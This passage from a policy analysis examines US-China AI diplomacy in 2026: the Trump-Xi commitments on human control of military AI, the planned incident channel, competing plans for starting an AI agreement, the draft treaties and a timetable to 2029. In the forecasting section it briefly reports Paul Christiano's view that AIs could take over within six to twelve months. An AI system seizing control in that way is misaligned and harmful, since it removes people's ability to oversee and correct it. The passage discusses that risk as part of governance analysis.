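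The Chinese account is similarly general. Xi said that the two countries should step up contacts and coordination, prevent AI risks, and make sure AI always stays under human control, according to Xinhua's Russian-language report of the meeting. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that the two sides also agreed to draw up an "action plan" for the relationship as a whole. On the same day, the two presidents and Vladimir Putin issued their declaration on nuclear risk.

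Bessent went further on 20 November, telling CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Reuters via AsiaOne, 2026).

If both governments stand by it, the commitment Bessent described is broader than the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. It is weaker in one respect, because Biden and Xi promised human *control* and Bessent described human *involvement*. An officer who approves a list of targets in a few seconds is involved in the decision but may not control it. Bessent also did not define a major action. That definition would matter a great deal, because drone units and missile defences already use software that picks out targets faster than people can.

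The evidence for the Shenzhen agreement is thinner than for the Lima one, for which both governments published matching wording. Treasury Secretary Bessent described the Shenzhen agreement on television the day after the meeting, and Xi's reported remarks on AI did not mention armed forces. The Chinese side may have agreed to exactly what Bessent said, or only that AI should stay under human control, which Bessent then applied to the military.

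### Was there a November session, and who answers the phone?

Neither government appears to have announced that the dialogue held its November session. The two sides may have met quietly, or they may count the leaders' conversation in Shenzhen as the session, since Bessent had said that meeting would advance the dialogue. In that case, only the two presidents and their closest aides took part in the second session, and the promised exchange on testing methods has yet to start. It is equally possible that the session was delayed. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

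The trade side of the same summits moved faster. In May Trump and Xi agreed to create a Board of Trade, and it held its first meeting on 13 November, according to BigGo Finance. It has a defined task, to choose about $30 billion of goods on each side for lower tariffs. The same leaders and envoys were involved in both trade and AI, so their level of interest can explain only part of the difference. Each government has had trade negotiators for decades, and a tariff list is easy to write down.

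No agency on either side has publicly taken charge of the incident channel. Bessent leads for the United States, but Asia Society notes that the Treasury has not traditionally had a major role in AI and that his small staff will be stretched. CAISI can test models but has no power over their release. The National Security Agency has expertise and influence, but as an intelligence agency it is an awkward partner for Beijing. Since June 2026, an executive order has invited companies to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before release, for classified tests of hacking ability. The order covers only part of what an AI incident might involve.

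China has a similar problem. Its internet regulator, industry ministry, foreign ministry, security services and armed forces all have a stake in AI, but none is clearly responsible for judging how dangerous an advanced model is. In July, MacCarthy and Schonander reported a rumour that Beijing might send Cai Qi, one of the seven members of the Communist Party's top committee, to the talks. He would bring authority but little technical knowledge.

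Both governments have a motive to make the channel work. In a Reuters report carried by ThePrint, Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment says that each wants to be able to manage a crisis that crosses borders. But a channel works only if both sides are willing to use it. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart, even though the two militaries had had a telephone link for fifteen years.

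### Counting one change of leader

The Biden-era commitments between the United States and China have been through only one change of leader, in the United States. Xi has led China throughout, so nobody knows how his successor would treat them.

| Commitment | Route | State in January 2025 | Under Trump | How to count it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement to hold AI talks, 2023 | Leaders | One meeting; second not arranged | No talks for 20 months, then a new dialogue | Ended, or altered if the new dialogue continues it |
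| Statement on nuclear decisions, 2024 | Leaders | Two months old | Still standing in mid-2026 | Kept |
| Military AI declaration, 2023 | State Department | Nearly 60 endorsements | Unclear | Left out |
| Network of AI safety institutes, 2024 | Commerce Department | Two months old | Institute and network renamed; institute redirected | Altered |
| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | Officials | US had signed, not ratified | Unclear | Left out; not binding on the US |
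| Dialogue and incident channel, 2026 | Leaders, through Bessent | Did not exist | Created | No change of leader yet |

If the Geneva talks count as ended, the leader-driven commitments have gone through two changes of leader with one ending, and the bureaucracy-driven ones have gone through one change with none. This is almost no evidence that bureaucracy-driven commitments last longer. If both kinds had the same 20 percent risk of ending when a new president arrives, the chance of this exact record would be about 26 percent (0.32 × 0.8). If the risk were 50 percent, the chance would be 25 percent (0.5 × 0.5). The record therefore cannot distinguish a fairly safe kind of commitment from a very fragile one.

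These three cases can't show whether the two routes differ in their risk of ending, either. Under the best-fitting theory, leader-driven commitments have a 50 percent risk and bureaucracy-driven ones have none, and the probability of the record is 50 percent. If both routes have the same risk, the best fit is one in three, and the probability of the record is about 30 percent. That ratio of 1.7 to 1 would not persuade anyone who had started with a different opinion. The result also depends on a single coding decision, because if the 2026 dialogue counts as a continuation of the 2023 agreement, neither route has any endings.

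The same election decided what happened to all three, so even these figures overstate the evidence. The comparison is also uneven, because officials worked mostly with allies on testing methods and general principles, while Biden and Xi were dealing with a rival on a technology in which their countries compete intensely. A network with Britain and Japan would probably have outlasted a dialogue with China, whoever had started each one. Some evidence could also come from Canada, Japan and South Korea, which belong to the network and have each changed leaders since it began.

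Trump let Biden's AI dialogue with Xi lapse, then started his own with Xi sixteen months into his term because one company's model, Mythos, had alarmed both governments. That alarm could fade before any agency has taken over the work. China's leadership could change as early as the Communist Party congress due in 2027, although Xi could instead begin a fourth term as party leader. Trump's successor takes office in January 2029.

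## Arguments about how to start an international AI agreement

Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December 2026, about 25 months before the next US president takes office. Researchers, former officials and campaigners disagree about how to use that time. Some want the two presidents to settle the main terms of an AI agreement themselves. Others want officials to work out definitions and tests and set up regular meetings first. A middle option is for the presidents to issue a short written order and immediately assign the work to named agencies.

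### Should the presidents go first?

The most detailed case for starting with presidents is Plan A, the recommendation in *AI 2040* by the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress. In its scenario, the American and Chinese governments act together to delay superintelligence (in the researchers' sense, not Trump's) from 2030 to 2040. Scott Alexander, who did some of the writing, calls a joint regulatory regime with China the plan's linchpin in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, said in a podcast interview (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026) that he expected a president to face the decision in 2028 or 2029. He wanted Washington to regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match.

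Guerreschi, who runs the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI, hopes to persuade Trump to lead a treaty, partly by appealing to his legacy. Stokes (2026), of the Center for a New American Security, has the narrower aim of getting Trump to define the rules for military AI in talks with Xi.

All of these arguments assume that only a head of government can overrule the people a limit would hurt. The record mostly supports this for ministries. Gorbachev gave up his intermediate-range missiles partly against the wishes of his generals, and the US arms control agency could not cancel the Multilateral Force without Johnson. There is less evidence about companies. Reagan overruled some of his own officials on CFCs, but DuPont had already dropped its opposition. No leader in the earlier agreements had to stop a fast-growing industry from developing its main product.

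A president who can overrule companies may not want to. Asia Times (2026) quotes Trump saying of the AI race in July, "Whoever wins that race is probably going to win." *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported in September that officials were discussing limits while Trump publicly rejected them, which is the reverse of what the leaders-first plan needs. Trump's power at home is also shrinking, since his party has lost Congress and he cannot run again. The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, argues that deals are secure only if each leader's domestic power is visible and the other leader respects it.

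The precedent Guerreschi chose also failed, as he acknowledges. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, President Truman's delegate, proposed to the UN that an international authority should control dangerous nuclear work. A State Department committee had drafted the original plan, and Baruch added punishments that no great power could veto. The Soviet Union rejected the proposal. Stalin was building his own bomb and might have refused any version, but Baruch's changes did not help.

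### How much time is there?

The other argument for going straight to presidents is that officials are too slow. The Institute for Peace & Diplomacy (2026) says that AI capabilities are doubling every four months and that this rules out an extended diplomatic process.

Recent forecasts make this worry more pressing. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published by the AI Futures Project on 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. Roughly, this means a company would rather rely on AI alone than employ the world's best human researchers without it. The update also gives a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

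Lifland and colleagues rely mainly on an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to. They calculate that AI itself has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given a speedup that large less than a 4 percent chance by November. Their simple extrapolations put the arrival of the superhuman researcher between July 2027 and the middle of 2028.

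Mowshowitz (2026) collects similar warnings in *Quickly, There's No Time*. Paul Christiano, a researcher who helped develop methods for training AI from human feedback, thinks AIs could take over within six to twelve months. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. Others expect it to take much longer. In a debate Patel published on 27 November, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040.

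How much durability matters depends on whose forecast is right. If Lifland and colleagues are right, the most dangerous period will begin under Trump and Xi, and an agreement that collapsed in February 2029 might already have achieved most of its purpose. If Erdil is right, an agreement would have to last through three presidential inaugurations, in 2029, 2033 and 2037, before full automation arrived.

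Even a deal negotiated between presidents may not be quick enough if the short forecasts are right. Ford and Brezhnev agreed on numbers in two days, but the treaty took another four and a half years. Harriman negotiated in Moscow for ten days, but only after five years of technical talks. Trump and Xi agreed in May to hold a dialogue on AI, and their governments took about eighteen weeks to have the first conversation.

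George H. W. Bush's nuclear cuts of 1991 are an example of a fast start. He announced them about three weeks after asking his advisers for ideas. He acted alone and called on the Soviet Union to follow, much as Kokotajlo wants the United States to regulate first. But Bush was giving orders to his own armed forces. A president who wanted to stop OpenAI or Google from training a model would need legal power over a private company, and China would need a way to verify that the company had stopped.

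### Should officials go first?

Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need to establish regular contact before anything goes wrong. They wrote the paper just after Trump and Xi's Washington summit, and the Institute for Security and Technology, a non-profit organisation in California, published it in September.

Kelly and Beall, in *Ahead of Beijing*, describe preparatory work, including testing frameworks and building relationships, as the foundation that serious dialogue requires. Kelly, a former White House official, had already taken part in this work at quiet meetings in Shanghai and Beijing. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, wanted the first talks to build a common understanding and leave specific outcomes for later. The Center for American Progress' *The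 U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) proposes that officials start by agreeing how to define urgent safety concerns.

Their central premise is that leaders cannot promise much until officials share definitions and tests. This holds well for limits that have to be measured. Kissinger agreed to a 15 percent limit on silo dimensions without realising that it allowed a 32 percent increase in volume, and Trump and Kim never agreed what denuclearization meant. The premise holds less well for simple promises. Biden and Xi did not need a shared test to say that humans would control nuclear launches. Even the Non-Proliferation Treaty was sent to other governments in 1967 with its inspection article blank.

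Officials can produce the definitions without an order from above on easy subjects, as the supplier groups did with their export lists, but they have often stalled on hard ones. Nitze and Kvitsinsky found a compromise on missiles during their walk in the Jura, but neither government accepted it. China's officials may also need time to form a view. A guest in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* recalls people involved in Chinese policy saying in September 2025 that AI safety was on the agenda but that they did not yet know what they thought about it. China has since set up a working group on technical standards for AI safety under Zhou Bowen, the head of Shanghai AI Lab. This gives officials who want shared tests someone to talk to, though a standards group cannot commit the government to a limit.

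The other premise is that regular contact continues even when countries quarrel. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren propose a standing dialogue that draws on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which American and Chinese officers discuss encounters at sea. They think such talks last when the meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see some value in them.

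The maritime talks only partly support this. China cancelled them in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and they did not resume until April 2024. The American and Soviet navies kept meeting after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, but Beijing has been more willing to suspend military talks to show its anger. AI talks have had similar problems. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, written by a former diplomat, says that earlier efforts turned into airings of grievances or failed because of unrelated issues, but it still treats talking as the first step.

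Some Americans worry that talks could lead to binding limits. R Street's *AI Dialogue with China* supports crisis channels but opposes signing any limit, since rivals could use the pause to catch up. R Street, a Washington think tank, notes that the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 and the Biological Weapons Convention also began with talks. The Soviet Union later ran a huge secret weapons programme in breach of the convention, so the objection to limits that nobody can check is serious. But dialogues rarely lead to binding limits by accident, and most of the official talks that went wrong, including the AI meeting in Geneva, ended with nothing to sign.

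### Can presidents start it and hand over at once?

A third plan would have Trump and Xi sign a short mandate that names the agencies responsible, gives them a task and sets a date for their report. Few people defend this exact plan, though several come close. NTI wanted the Shenzhen summit to produce "clear directives" for expert talks. Singer (2026), of the Carnegie Endowment, urged the two governments in May to use the Beijing summit to start a conversation that draws on companies' technical knowledge while allowing for their interests. He sees US–China work as the foundation for global measures, such as better physical security at biological laboratories.

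The plan assumes that presidents need to give the subject only brief attention and that competent agencies are ready to take over. The London mandate for New START fits these assumptions, as does the committee that Alfonsín and Sarney set up, which kept working after both had left office.

The evidence that mixed agreements avoid the choice between leader-driven and bureaucracy-driven ones is partly circular. An agreement counts as mixed only if agencies took it over, so when a handover fails, as it did after Singapore, the agreement stays in the leader-driven group. This makes the mixed group look better than it should. Even with this bias, three of the four mixed agreements suffered serious damage.

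A fairer test is to compare all the efforts that leaders started by whether each began with a named agency and a defined task. The mandates for New START and for Argentina and Brazil did. The Singapore statement and the Filoli agreement to hold AI talks did not, and both soon stalled. Trump and Xi's 2026 initiatives fit the pattern, since their Board of Trade had a defined task and their AI dialogue did not.

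This finding about handovers is modest, because presidents who can agree on a precise task may already have settled most of their differences, and the precise mandate would then get credit for that earlier agreement. A precise mandate also may not survive a change of president. Vladivostok had delegations and numbers and still collapsed when Carter took office. Finally, the mandate leaves open how much AI development to restrict. If the presidents leave that decision to the agencies, the talks may stall as the test ban talks did over inspections.

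The choice of agency also matters, because whoever runs an AI channel will have a large say in what counts as an incident. In DigiChina's forum on the Beijing summit, Cory Combs of the research firm Trivium China likewise argues that the Treasury will have more influence over which Chinese investments count as sensitive, because Bessent will chair the new Board of Investment.

### How AI differs from missiles

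Governments own their missiles, but private companies build the most capable AI models. According to The Next Web's *The US plans to raise AI-directed cyberattacks with China, Nikkei reports*, the leading US laboratories take a harder line on China than the rest of the industry, which makes it difficult for Washington to enter talks with one position. The closest precedents are the Montreal Protocol and the supplier groups, which also had to control private business and relied on national laws that limited what companies could make or sell.

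AI also changes faster than missiles do. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) uses an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. Suppose a treaty bans any training run above 10²⁴ operations. Two years later, a run at that limit would produce a model as capable as one that needed 9 × 10²⁴ operations at the signing, which is more than the roughly 4 × 10²⁴ used for DeepSeek-R1, a strong Chinese model of 2025. After ten years, the length of New START's original term, a run at the limit would match one that needed about 59,000 (3¹⁰) times as much computing at the signing. Single inventions can also cause sudden jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed to about a seventh.

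An AI agreement would also be harder to inspect than a missile treaty. Inspectors can count silos and watch a missile plant's gates, but the relevant AI chips sit in ordinary-looking data centres and can do many kinds of work. Scher and colleagues would require anyone with more than 16 advanced chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, to keep them in monitored facilities. Governments would also interview scientists and protect whistleblowers to detect banned research. *What Plan A Cannot Verify* adds that even when inspections expose evidence, they cannot make a president act on it. Something similar happened under the INF Treaty, when American intelligence found the banned Russian missile and Russia kept it.

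Some critics reject the comparison with missiles altogether. Yang (2026), in *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile*, argues for a model closer to disease control. Countries fighting an epidemic depend on each other to report outbreaks quickly, and the planned incident channel is meant for similarly quick reporting of AI incidents. But reporting does not limit what anyone builds, so this model suits accidents and misuse better than a race to superintelligence.

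Finally, arms control negotiators knew whom to deal with on the other side. Soviet officers knew which American office handled complaints about warships, but neither Washington nor Beijing has a public agency in charge of AI incidents. Before the September talks, reporters at The Next Web did not know whether He Lifeng or Ding Xuexiang, a member of the Communist Party's top committee, would lead for China.

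### What Congress could supply

Three major proposals in Congress would create an American counterpart. None was law on 4 December 2026, when Transformer, a publication about AI policy, compared them in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish tests for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

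| Proposal | Distinctive provisions | What it would add to an agreement |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | No binding federal safety standards | A regulator that could test models and meet Chinese officials |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Government approval before an advanced model's release | A way to keep a promise about releases |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft, one Republican backer) | Evaluators inside companies; limits on how fast capabilities grow | A way to keep a promise about development |

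The differences matter because a government cannot credibly promise what it has no power to enforce. Under the MONITOR Act, a president could promise Beijing to block the release of a certain kind of model. But a company might still train that model and use it internally, and the short forecasts suggest that much of the danger would begin at that stage. Only the SAFE AI Act would let the government slow development, and most of its measures would not start for 18 months.

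Putting the regulator in the Commerce Department has a drawback for diplomacy, because the department also controls exports of AI chips. It tightened those rules again three days before the Shenzhen meeting. Chinese officials would be discussing safety with the department that restricts their computing power, which would make it even harder to keep safety separate from export controls.

A law would also survive a change of president more easily than CAISI would. CAISI is the Commerce Department's testing centre, and its job changed when Trump revoked Biden's order. But these bills expire when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so their sponsors will have to introduce them again. Trump would have to sign one, or two-thirds of both houses would have to override his veto.

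### What the draft treaties provide

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, have written a full draft of an international AI agreement, with parts modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Council of Europe's AI convention shows what governments have been willing to sign.

| | Scher and colleagues' draft | Council of Europe AI convention | Non-Proliferation Treaty |
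|---|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Binding, with many details in annexes | Binding, but flexible on private companies | Binding, with separate inspection agreements |
| Standing body | Executive Council, at first only the US and China, and a technical body | Conference of the member countries | None of its own; the IAEA inspects |
| Leaving | Countries outside lose access to AI chips | Three months' notice | Three months' notice, with reasons |
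| Review | Thresholds can change after it takes effect | The conference reviews how it works | Conference every five years |

The draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues want it to last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous, possibly for decades. They also recognise that two countries are not enough. They estimate that if only the US paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that a pause by only the US and China might gain a couple of years.

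Although Nyarko found that Senate treaties last longer, a binding treaty would not stop a president from leaving. The draft instead tries to deter countries from leaving or staying out by barring those outside it from owning or running large numbers of AI chips. This might deter most countries, but it would be a weak threat against the United States, whose companies design the leading chips. The threat would be stronger against China, which still struggles to make enough of its own, so Beijing may see the penalty as one-sided.

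Review is the more urgent problem. Keeping the training limit as strict would mean cutting it to a third of its previous level every year. Either of the Executive Council's two members could probably block a cut, and the limit would loosen whenever they failed to agree. The Nuclear Suppliers Group has a similar weakness. It would be safer for the limit to tighten automatically unless both governments agreed otherwise. The navies' agreement outlasted the space agreement in 1982 for the same reason, because it renewed automatically.

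Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that Plan A has a bigger political problem. The plan attracts China by giving it access to algorithms and time to catch up, the concessions Washington would find hardest to accept. Friedman also argues that Beijing would regard a deal that preserved a clear American lead as containment. Harding (2026), in *Predictability Without Breakthrough*, a Heritage Foundation paper on the Beijing summit, expects no "grand bargains" between the two countries.

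The AI Futures Project does not expect its plan to happen either. Friedman reports that the project gives the plan a 3 to 15 percent chance of happening and, if it does happen, about a 48 percent chance of collapsing or being seriously damaged within ten years. That is about 6 percent a year if the risk is constant. *A short summary of AI 2040* lists the failures the project foresees, including an initial treaty that falls through and verification research that takes longer than planned.

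Scher and colleagues suggest that an agreement that might start sooner could begin with confidence-building and transparency measures, then add limits as political support grows. Although their draft is the most drastic, they agree about the first step with those who would have officials start the process.

### A timetable to January 2029

New START took 22 months from the presidents' mandate to entry into force. An AI agreement that took as long would need a mandate by mid-March 2027 to take effect before the next inauguration, and its negotiators would not have an earlier treaty like START I to copy. If the agreement depended on a law like the SAFE AI Act, with its 18-month delay, Congress would have to pass that law by 20 July 2027.

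| By | Presidents first | Officials first | Presidents start, agencies take over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miami, December 2026 | Trump and Xi agree what to limit | Officials hold the session due in November | Trump and Xi name agencies, a task and a reporting date |
| March 2027 | Delegations begin drafting | Both sides define an incident and test the channel | Agencies meet, with career officials in charge |
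| July 2027 | A US law gives the government power over training | Shared tests of models begin | Agencies report to the presidents; a US law creates a permanent regulator |
| Autumn 2027, Communist Party congress | China's leadership reaffirms the terms | A scheduled meeting goes ahead as usual | A standing body has staff and a budget |
| Summer 2028 | Congress votes on the agreement | Officials propose limits that they have tested | The presidents approve limits and Congress votes |
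| 20 January 2029 | Binding limits and inspections are in place | The channel and tests work; limits are still a proposal | A first set of limits is in force, with officials running it |

The presidents-first approach is the least likely to stay on schedule, because it needs a law that Trump has shown no sign of wanting. Without one, he could still make a political commitment, but the next president could drop it on the first day. However, as a Republican known for confronting China, Trump could make an agreement harder for a Republican successor to attack, which no official could do.

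The officials-first schedule is the most likely to produce something by 2029, but the result would be small. A new president would inherit a working telephone line and some shared tests, which cost little to keep. However, Lifland and colleagues forecast that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, and under this schedule officials would not yet have proposed any limits by then. In *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous*, Gewirtz and Sheehan argue that the two countries are not ready to slow down but still have plenty to discuss, and this schedule is largely consistent with that view.

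The first two dates matter most for the quick handover. Trump and Xi could write the mandate in an afternoon in Miami if their staffs had prepared it. But the officials who now run the AI talks also run the trade talks, and Yang notes that in September the two countries extended their trade truce by only two months. If the truce breaks down early in 2027, a mandate addressed to Bessent and He Lifeng could end too. Naming a technical agency on each side would reduce that risk, and CAISI and Zhou Bowen's group are existing candidates.

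Under any of the plans, officials could also protect the talks from the US presidential transition by briefing both parties' nominees in the summer of 2028 and scheduling the next meeting for March 2029. The new president would then have to cancel a meeting to end the talks, whereas in 2025 Trump only had to leave the next one unscheduled.
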